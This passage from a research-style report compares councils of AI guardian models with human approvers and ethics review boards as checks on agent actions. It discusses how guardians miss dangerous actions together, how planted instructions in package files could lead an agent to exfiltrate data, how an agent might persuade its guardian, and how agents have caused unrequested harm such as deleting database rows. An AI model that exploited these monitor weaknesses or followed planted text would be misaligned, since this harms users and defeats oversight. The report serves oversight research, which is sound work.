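Some of the test cases should be attacks, because in Zanolini's experiment, how often two guardians failed together on ordinary payments didn't predict how often they failed together under attack. Tests should also be repeated, because guardians don't always give the same answer twice. Zanolini ran each attack on 20 or 40 payments and counted a guardian as fooled if it gave the wrong answer on at least half.

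The following counts are invented. Guardians A, B and C each review 200 dangerous actions, and each misses 34 of them, or 17 percent.

| Guardians that missed the action | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|
| None | 138 |
| A only | 9 |
| B only | 9 |
| C only | 16 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 3 |
| All three | 12 |

Rearranging the formula for the joint miss rate gives the correlation between two guardians with the same miss rate m:

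r = (share that both miss − m²) / (m(1 − m))

A and B had 22 misses in common, or 11 percent of the actions, so their correlation is (0.11 − 0.0289) / 0.1411, or 0.57. A and C had 15 in common, as did B and C, so the correlation for each of those pairs is 0.33.

All three guardians missed the same 12 actions, whereas independent errors would have produced about one shared miss. If one objection is enough to block an action, the council's miss rate is 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 10 percent.

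The guardians also review 1,000 harmless actions. A and B block four each, including two that they both block, and C blocks 20 others, so the council stops 26 in total.

The counts give the company more reason to keep B than correlation does. Going by correlation alone, it would drop B, which looks like a copy of A. Without B, the council would miss three more of the 200 dangerous actions and block two fewer harmless ones. Without C, it would miss ten more dangerous actions and block 20 fewer harmless ones. If 20 in 10,000 real actions are dangerous, B's veto is worth having when a miss does more than about 67 times as much harm as a false block. C's veto is worth having when a miss does more than about 200 times as much harm.

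The 12 shared misses deserve the closest look. If most of them depended on a fact that no guardian could see, the company needs another record or an outside confirmation. If they came from planted text, the company needs guardians that resist such text, or a fixed rule.

The company should repeat the test whenever it updates a guardian or the agent, and periodically between updates, since a developer may change a model without renaming it. It should compare the individual cases as well as the totals, because a rise from 12 shared misses to 15 could easily be chance. It also needs to keep some cases that it never uses to adjust the guardians, or the scores will overstate how much the council has improved.

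### What independence costs

Testing is fairly cheap. Zanolini spent about $120 on access to the larger models and ran the small ones on two desktop-class machines. Running a council costs more, and a two-round debate triples the cost because every guardian answers three times. Connecting each guardian to its own record takes engineering work, and persuading other departments or companies to sign confirmations takes further effort.

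The agent also has to wait for the slowest answer it needs. If each of three guardians is slow on 5 percent of reviews, independently of the others, about 14 percent of actions will wait for at least one slow reply. Salfeld-Nebgen considers the delay from collecting confirmations reasonable for high-stakes actions but possibly excessive for routine ones.

More sources also mean more false blocks. In the invoice test with 300 bad invoices, adding rules to the model raised the number of legitimate invoices on hold from two to seven out of 200. A cautious guardian can cause many more. When an invoice email contained a trace of apparent tampering, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30 percent of correct payments, while three other models rejected none. Zanolini calculates that if two of three guardians each wrongly rejected 30 percent of payments independently, requiring all three approvals would let through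 only 49 percent of correct payments, while requiring any two would let through 91 percent.

A company that insists on guardians from a third or fourth model family may have to give a veto to a weak one. The two best monitors in Jha's study, from the Qwen and Gemma families, scored 0.80 and 0.78. Jha later added larger models from two other families to get more strong monitors, but the one from Mistral scored 0.41. The other, OLMo-2-32B, scored 0.17, not far above guessing, although it was the largest model in the study.

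## Guardians compared with a single human approver

A company could avoid most of the cost of a council by having the server's administrator approve every command instead. Claude Code originally worked this way, with developers as the approvers. The arrangement depends on the administrator reviewing each request carefully, but approval fatigue makes people less careful when almost every request is harmless.

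### Approval fatigue

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Carelessness is probably more common than these figures suggest, since people don't always notice it in themselves.

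The requests also give people little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

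A rising approval rate can reflect either habit or learned trust in a good agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Yu and colleagues think habit is a likelier explanation than improvement in the agents' code over the seven months studied, because approval rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. However, they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

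### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An administrator who never opens the folder because three guardians have approved is making an error of omission.

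*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

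A trial with a real AI system found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help, and adopting wrong advice made their diagnosis worse in only 12 of them, or 0.2 percent. The rate is so low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times, and those 12 assessments are 10 percent of the 120. A reliable guardian would likewise give an administrator few chances to follow bad advice, but the administrator could still be misled when the guardian is wrong.

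Adding a person to a capable AI may also improve results less than one would expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two randomized trials in which doctors with AI help did better than doctors without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People are also more likely to correct an AI if they are asked to decide before they see its recommendation, according to *Trusting the Tool*. A company that wants the administrator's independent opinion should therefore ask for it before showing the guardians' votes.

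### One dangerous command and 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic published the most direct comparison so far between human approvers and a guardian. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, but approving it never ran anything dangerous.

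The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's guardian blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and had blocked only six that it allowed.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Guardian allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

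If either the person or the guardian could veto a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person who looked at every command would have raised the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points over the guardian alone. If both had to object, they would have stopped only 137, or 13.0 percent. The result would be the same if the testers could override the guardian's blocks and made the same choices as they did at the ordinary prompts, though they might be more careful with a command they knew a guardian had blocked.

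The guardian and the testers also tended to miss the same commands, though only slightly more often than would be expected by chance. In all, 110 commands got past both, compared with about 100 (116 × 910 / 1,053) if their misses had been independent. The testers stopped 14.6 percent of the commands that the guardian blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed, perhaps because some commands were harder for anyone to recognize as dangerous.

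Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the guardian's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't easily explain why testers let through more than 80 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session. Some may not have understood the commands or may have assumed that the agent knew what it was doing.

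The testers may also have had little reason to care, since they weren't working on their own projects. Someone who thinks a test environment is disposable can approve a deletion without being careless in general. The guardian's developer ran the comparison and published it in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The announcement gave no false-block rates from the test, so the counts don't show how much of the guardian's lead came from objecting more often. More frequent objections are probably not the main reason in routine work, since the guardian blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test and people refuse about 3 percent of prompts in ordinary use.

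### People do better in some settings

No independent group appears to have repeated the study. The nearest comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

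People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and about 6 percent of the actions the tasks required. A Claude model that judged each action once flagged all seven cases of overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions (27 percent). Seven cases are too few to measure the model's miss rate, which could be as high as about 35 percent.

A second group decided only on the ten actions that the model had flagged. They approved 46.1 percent of the overreach, slightly more than the 40.3 percent approved by people who reviewed everything, so having fewer requests to review did not by itself make people stricter.

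Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 88 percent of people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. But people also approved actions they had ruled out themselves. A third group wrote rules in advance, mostly telling the assistant to ask first. When the assistant asked about 56 overreach actions that these people had earlier said it should never take, they approved 24.

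Better displays can help human approvers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe request, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send report.csv, a file it built several steps earlier from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

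With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests. With a display that repeated the user's instruction and traced the file back to the invoices, they approved 24.2 percent. They also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and refused 14.2 percent of the safe requests instead of 8.3 percent. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 percent, and the further gain from organizing them was small enough to be due to chance.

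| Study | Bad requests | People blocked | AI blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | 89.0% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | All 7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | Not compared |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller display | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 89.2%, on separate cases |

The miss rate of human approvers clearly varies. The people in the last three rows had no other work to do, and they saw bad requests often enough to keep looking for them. The testers in Anthropic's study had coding to do and saw one bad request among dozens of good ones. A developer using an agent is usually in the testers' position, so 13.6 percent may be closer to everyday practice than the higher figures, though it is weak evidence of what a careful person can do.

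### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that people are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of plans, the outlines that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work. Plans probably need changing more often than commands do, but the figure shows that people will object when they can clearly see what the agent intends.

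Many users also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. For these users, the realistic alternative to a guardian is often no review.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

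Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, because the safety systems selected them for review and may flag harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode include 20 with serious unrequested harm, and the systems flag all 20. If they also flag 297 harmless manual sessions and 813 harmless automatic ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm is 6.3 percent in manual mode and 2.4 percent in automatic mode, although the two modes are equally safe.

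Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. On the other hand, auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, which gives it more opportunities to do harm in each session. The field data are consistent with the experiment, but on their own they can't show that guardians prevent more harm than people do.

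### When a human veto is worth adding

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This fits the evidence, because such changes are rare enough for someone to read each one carefully. A human veto would cut the guardian's miss rate from 11.0 to 2.7 percent if the reviewer caught 75.8 percent of dangerous actions, as the volunteers with the fuller display did, and if the reviewer's misses were independent of the guardian's. With the testers' actual record, the veto would have cut it only to 10.4 percent. The more careful reviewer would probably also refuse more safe actions, but briefly delaying a database change is usually much less harmful than losing the database.

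Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He is more worried about planted instructions and wants more independent confirmation that auto mode stops them. For example, the instructions for a software package might tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a program that secretly sends the user's data to an attacker.

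A person reading that command would probably approve it too, since nothing in its text looks wrong. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested automated approvers on commands whose harmful behavior was hidden inside the tools they called. With each of six existing systems, at least 35.3 percent of cases ended in harm. Their own system first runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace, then shows an AI approver what changed. It reduced the rate of harm to 7.8 percent and blocked only 1.0 percent of matching safe tasks. A human approver could use the same report of what changed, but reading one for every command would be tedious. Willison would rather limit the damage in advance by running agents where they can't reach data or tools that an attacker could use to cause harm.

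## Guardians compared with human review boards

When a decision can wait, many institutions give it to a review board rather than to one person. A review board is a standing group of people with formal power to approve, change or refuse proposals. The closest human counterpart to a council of guardians is the research ethics board, which decides whether a study involving people may go ahead. Like a council, it judges a proposal before anyone acts on it and combines several votes by a fixed rule.

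### How an ethics board works

A researcher who wants to try a new stroke treatment sends a review board the study's detailed plan, called a protocol, and the consent form that patients will sign. In the United States the board is called an institutional review board, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) governs who may sit on it. The board must have at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and at least one who has no other tie to the institution and no immediate relative with such a tie. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may give the board information about it, but can't otherwise take part in the review. The Food and Drug Administration's version of the rules, in the government's online eCFR, adds that the members can't all come from one profession.

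A US review board has at least five members and approves a study by a majority vote of those present at a meeting. It is like a council of AI guardians that has approval power and uses majority rule. The rules require only one member from outside the institution, and the other members can outvote that person.

The board can approve the study, require changes first, or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. The hospital's managers can stop a study the board has approved, but they can't go ahead with one it has refused. Unlike a guardian that has approved a deletion, the board can also suspend or end its approval later if the researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

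Low-risk studies can go through expedited review, a faster process in which one experienced board member can approve a study but only the full board can reject it. This is the reverse of a council in which any guardian can block an action and none can approve it alone. Expedited review makes sense when a study could do little harm, because the main danger is then rejecting it needlessly.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions that Meta has already made about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and can order the company to restore a post or take it down. Meta has promised to obey these rulings unless doing so would break the law, but treats the board's wider policy recommendations as advice. Meta funds the board through a trust, set up with $130 million, so that the company can't cut the budget in response to a ruling it dislikes. An ethics board usually has no such protection from the institution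 that houses it. Reviewing decisions afterwards is reasonable for posts, which Meta can restore, but a guardian would need to review the deletion of a payroll file with no backup before it happened.

### How fast and consistent boards are

Large medical studies make it possible to compare review boards, because hospitals in many places need approval for the same protocol. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) examines the approval of a brain injury study at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. The study planned to collect scans, blood samples and other data from patients. Approval took between one and 535 days, with a median of 114.

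Countries also disagreed about what kind of study it was. Fourteen classed it as purely observational, while France and Hungary classed it as interventional. In eight countries the first approval came after a single round of review, but in the other ten the reviewers wanted answers or changes first. No application failed. (The hospitals didn't all have separate boards. In five of the countries, one approval covered every hospital.)

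US boards were quicker with a simpler study, in which nurses noted small failures in hospital routine on pocket cards. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports that all 14 hospitals got approval, after an average of 14 working days. Twelve used expedited review and two took the study to a full board. A board in San Antonio had already approved the study with spoken consent, and one hospital accepted that decision. Of the 13 boards that did their own review, 12 required written consent.

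*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (Kästner, Behre and colleagues, 2015) reports on 35 submissions to boards in Germany and Austria for two studies of vulnerable patients, such as children or people who have just had a stroke. No board objected, though boards might be expected to disagree more about such patients. Decisions took from 0 to 130 days. Fifteen boards asked for changes to the consent forms and four suggested changes to the protocols. Of the 65 changes requested to the consent forms, 23 concerned grammar or readability and only two concerned the risks of the treatment or test. The risks may have been clear already, since the boards at the coordinating hospitals had reviewed both studies first.

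Some of the delay in human review has little to do with ethics. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen et al., 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. Three of the 15 committees handled 30 percent of the trials but produced 82 percent of the unusually slow committee reviews. Waits also tended to be longer when staff had heavier workloads or other offices did extra reviews. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the reviews, and they note that a delay can be appropriate when a protocol needs revision.

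Inconsistency alone doesn't show which board was right. The San Antonio board may have been too relaxed about consent, or the 12 that wanted signatures may have been adding paperwork to a harmless study. Some differences may also reflect local law. Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the absence of refusals could mean that the protocols were sound or that the boards were lenient. Nobody in these studies submitted a protocol with a known serious flaw, so there is no miss rate to compare with a guardian's.

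### AI and human reviewers of research papers

Scientific conferences have come closer to measuring how well reviewers judge. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). Committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of them, so the reviewers did somewhat better than chance.

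In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the 2021 experiment as a benchmark for an automated reviewer. Their system uses one model to write five reviews of a paper and then, acting as a senior reviewer, decide whether to accept it. They tested it on papers from another conference, ICLR, whose decisions are public.

The main measure is balanced accuracy. It averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. A reviewer that rejects every paper scores 50 percent.

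| | People, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because the model couldn't have seen the decisions on them in training. Its balanced accuracy on them equaled that of the human reviewers, but the humans reviewed different papers, and the "correct" answer in each case was only the decision of another set of reviewers. The comparison therefore shows that the model predicted a conference's decisions about as well as one committee predicted another's, but not that either could recognize good research.

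Despite their similar scores, the people and the automated reviewer also tended to make opposite errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals deserve refusal. At the rates in the first two columns, the people would approve 17 of those 100 and reject 468 good proposals, while the automated reviewer would approve 45 and reject 153. An AI guardian can therefore match people on average and still miss far more of the proposals it should veto. Conference reviewers have to be strict because space is limited, but an ethics board has no quota, so its members might behave differently.

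Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviewers by their criticisms rather than their verdicts. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60.0 percent of the criticisms from a GPT-5.2 reviewer to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the points that AI reviewers raised were not raised by any human reviewer. However, the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, while human reviewers averaged 8.8, so the limit may have excluded the AI reviewers' weaker criticisms.

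Pairs of different AI reviewers also overlapped on 21.0 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3.1 percent for pairs of people. The limit of five could explain part of this difference too, if each AI kept to the most obvious problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement people, and that a panel made up only of AI would probably narrow the range of views. The AI reviewers' typical faults included a weak grasp of the conventions in a specialized field and exaggerating minor problems.

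Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, found a similar pattern in scores for 160 conference abstracts. Three models agreed well with one another about an abstract's likely impact, with a reliability of 0.76 where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.04 to 0.31. The formulas behind these figures differ slightly, but the gap is large. A council could therefore be unanimous, and so seem reliable, on a matter of judgment where people would disagree with all of its members.

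### AI review of ethics applications

No published study appears to compare an AI's verdicts with real ethics boards' decisions on the same applications. The nearest is *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly in Shanghai. They took 100 real applications, removed identifying details, and had experts mark the rules each one broke. They then tested how many of these violations AI systems could find.

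General-purpose models found 12 to 18 percent of the violations when they received only the application, and 46 to 63 percent when the researchers also supplied the relevant rules and passages. With the same help, a small model that the researchers had trained on ethics texts found 94 percent, though about a quarter of the violations it reported weren't real. Supplying the rules also helped the coding guardians that Yang and colleagues tested.

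The applications were mostly routine life-science studies, and no human reviewers took the test, so nobody knows whether a board would have found more than 94 percent. Boards also do more than check rules. For harder cases, Ding and colleagues built a simulated committee with six expert roles, including a lawyer, a doctor and a member of the public. The experts review the proposal separately, then question a simulated researcher. An AI secretary writes up any unresolved issues.

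The researchers tried this committee on ten invented proposals. One was to trace a hereditary disease through families, with optional genetic tests. The committee noticed that a test might reveal that a child wasn't biologically related to a parent, and the simulated researcher had no plan for telling the family. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 raised privacy and consent but missed this danger. That was a useful finding, but the study gives no overall score for the committee. An AI also answered the committee's questions, and its answers couldn't show what a real researcher had planned.

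Other tests have covered the clerical side of review. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025), Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues in Japan had GPT-4o extract facts from a research protocol and consent form. It described the study's design, risks and benefits accurately in all ten trials, and its aims and background in eight. One person assessed the results, and GPT-4o wasn't asked to make any ethical judgments. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a similar check of six British clinical trial applications, in which three models compared participant information sheets with national standards.

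Models disagree much more when no rule settles a case. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues asked five models whether they endorsed a proposed action in each of 60 short medical dilemmas. The models disagreed on 27 of the 59 dilemmas that all five answered. They disagreed on seven of the nine cases about research ethics, but nine cases are too few to show that this subject is especially hard for them.

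The voting rule can make a large difference to what a council allows. All five models endorsed the action in seven of the 59 cases, so a council that gave each member a veto would have allowed only those seven, while majority rule would have allowed at least 19. In 12 cases the only objection came from Llama-3-8B, a small model that rejected most actions. Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers, so the results can't show whether Llama's objections were justified or just obstructive.

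### How the two compare

The evidence about boards and the evidence about guardians mostly come from different tasks, and some supposed advantages rest on argument alone.

| | Guardians and other AI reviewers | Human boards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can answer while the agent waits | One day to 535 days in the European study | Measured, on different tasks |
| Volume | One AI conference used AI to review all 22,977 main submissions | 15 California committees handled 807 eligible trials in a year | Measured, on different tasks |
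| Consistency | Each model repeated its answer in 85–100% of ethics cases | Boards treated the same study differently | Measured, but repeating oneself differs from agreeing with others |
| Independence of members | Reviewers often raise the same points | Reviewers rarely do, but board members confer and may share an employer | Measured for separate reviewers, argued for boards |
| Local knowledge | Limited to the records supplied and past training | Members may know the place and people | Argued |
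| Questioning applicants | Possible, but uncommon in current guardians | Routine | Use by boards measured, benefit argued |
| Reasons | Immediate, but not always the real cause of the verdict | Required for a refusal, but uneven in quality | Mostly argued |
| Liability | Can't answer for a mistake | People and institutions can | Argued |
| Public legitimacy | Uncertain | Rests partly on human judgment and outside members | Argued |

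Guardians decide faster than ethics boards, but comparing their speeds is slightly misleading because a board approves a plan, while a guardian usually judges one command at a time. Once a board has approved a study, the researchers can take thousands of blood samples without asking again. A board that meets every two weeks can't review each of an agent's commands, but it might not need to if it could settle in advance what the agent is allowed to do.

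Kohli's estimate of effective votes also suggests that people judge more independently than models do. But members of a board hear one another speak, and a confident chair may sway them much as a majority sways models.

*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) argues that what counts as an acceptable risk or proper consent can depend on participants' culture, education and circumstances. It proposes training a model on a review board's own past decisions so that the model learns what matters locally. The paper acknowledges that this might also preserve the board's blind spots. If earlier members paid too little attention to one group of patients, the model could learn to do the same. No study described here measured how often local knowledge changes a board's decision.

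A board can also ask the applicant what a vague sentence means. A council could question an agent, but Anthropic hides this kind of text from its guardian because it fears the agent could persuade the guardian. A researcher who lies to an ethics board also risks their career, and an agent faces no comparable risk. A council would therefore do better to question the user or a system outside the agent's control.

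Human reviewers don't always give better reasons than models do. Fukataki and colleagues note that reviewers on some Japanese boards write as little as "no issues", and Porsdam Mann and colleagues complain that US boards often explain their decisions poorly. Models readily produce explanations, but these may not describe what produced the answer. Models can also agree for different reasons. In two of the seven cases Mitsuyama and colleagues examined in which all five models answered no, the models' main justifications differed materially. Someone trying to fix a rejected proposal would need to know all of those objections.

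The liability argument is that an AI can't bear legal or moral responsibility for a bad decision. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* adds that human errors happen within a system of professional norms and accountability, which AI tools lack. This is a good reason to make a person or institution answerable for a council, but it isn't evidence that the council would make more mistakes than a human board. A human board that nobody holds to account also has this problem.

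Public legitimacy is harder to assess. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that participants may think a board that uses AI has abandoned its duty, even if its reviews improve. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports a fear that commercial ethics boards would use AI to put efficiency first. Researchers pay these boards to review their work, so the worry about incentives would remain even if the AI were accurate. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* studies how people regard GPT-4's advice on personal dilemmas, but trusting advice is different from accepting an official decision.

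### Dividing the work

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that AI check applications for missing information, flag possible problems, look up similar past cases and draft a preliminary report. People would make the difficult judgments and the final decisions. Tests give the most support to using AI for the checking, since models can extract facts and, when given the right rules, find many violations. There is much less evidence that models can weigh a risk to one group against a benefit to another, and their disagreements are hardest to handle where no rule applies.

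This suggests that a council's guardians should handle routine actions covered by clear rules, and that people should review actions that are contested or irreversible. For example, a person should review an action that would permanently delete customer records, even if every guardian approved it.

The strongest practical objection is that whoever screens the cases decides which ones people see. A board that reads only flagged applications can't correct the screen's misses, and will probably think the screen works well because the board sees only the problems the screen found. If the general-purpose models in the Shanghai test had worked without the rules, they would have hidden more than 80 percent of the violations from such a board.

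A review board can let an AI raise concerns about an application but never approve one. The board still reads every application, so the AI does no harm by missing a problem unless members become less careful because they expect it to find the problems. This arrangement saves little time, because large savings come only when people stop reading some of the applications, and then no one sees what the AI missed in them.

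A board can instead read a random sample of what the screen has cleared. Suppose the screen clears 1,000 applications, ten of which have a serious problem. If the board reads 50 and recognizes every problem it sees, it has only about a 40 percent chance of finding any of the ten. It would have to read about 260 for a 95 percent chance, which is still almost three-quarters fewer than reading them all. Finding one would show that the screen makes mistakes, but most of the bad applications would probably remain among the 740 that nobody read.

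People can also do more of their work before the screening starts. A company's review board could approve a written plan for the full server, much as an ethics board approves a protocol. The plan might let the agent delete exports more than a year old if no scheduled job reads them, and require a person's approval to delete anything without a backup. The guardians would then check each command against the plan. The board would spend its time on questions that need judgment, and the guardians would have the explicit limits that they handle best. Nobody appears to have tested such an arrangement, and it would fail if the board forgot to mention scheduled jobs, because the guardians could then approve deleting exports that those jobs read.

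## What authority people keep over the council

If a review board writes the plan for the full server and guardians check each command against it, people influence every deletion through the plan without watching any of them happen. Whether that counts as human oversight depends on which decisions people have to make themselves.

### Three views of human oversight

The strictest view is that a person must decide every significant case before the decision takes effect. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, came close to this view in a 2025 resolution that *The red flag for AI?* quotes. The Assembly said oversight is "unlikely to be meaningful or effective" if people have recourse only after a decision has affected them. The best argument for this view is that some harm is permanent. A later complaint won't restore a deleted payroll file that had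 no backup, or get a family the house they couldn't buy because a bank's program wrongly refused them a loan.

A person's approval protects people only if that person reads the request, and Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Matt Palmer, the security specialist who wrote *The red flag for AI?*, compares universal human review to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a law can limit the requirement for human decisions to grave cases. Palmer himself wants a person to handle the few decisions that seriously affect an individual.

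Another view is that people should set the rules and audit the results. People can think harder about a rule than about the fiftieth approval request of the day, and one good rule settles thousands of cases the same way. An auditor can also see patterns that no approver would, such as an agent that deletes one colleague's branches every week. But an audit can come too late. If a rule leaves out scheduled jobs, for example, the audit may not find the gap until after the payroll run. This approach therefore works best for actions that someone can undo.

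Palmer thinks authority, competence and independence should belong to the oversight system as a whole. His best argument is that the danger peculiar to AI is one error repeated many times. He expects testing before launch, live monitoring and circuit breakers to control that danger better than a person reviewing each decision before it takes effect. He would also accept review by a genuinely different AI model.

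But a system can have all these qualities without anyone being able to use them together. The guardians might be competent, the manager might have authority but never see a case, and the auditor might be independent but unable to stop anything. Palmer's view is sound only if some named person has enough knowledge, time and power to change an outcome. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, made a similar demand in *AI: protecting human rights through smart oversight* (2025). He said that people must always be in charge, and that their oversight must be "smart, empowered, and enabled" rather than just a human presence.

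### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Its text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state.

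A guardian isn't a natural person, so a council can't be the overseer that Article 14 requires. But the article lets developers build oversight measures into the system, and a council that drew a bank employee's attention to doubtful refusals might well count as one. The article also doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. They work like a council of two in which either member can veto. However, according to a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both people may come from the same organization and one may be the system's operator. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing,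 migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to someone losing their freedom.

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

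| Duty | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | Starts 2 December 2027 |
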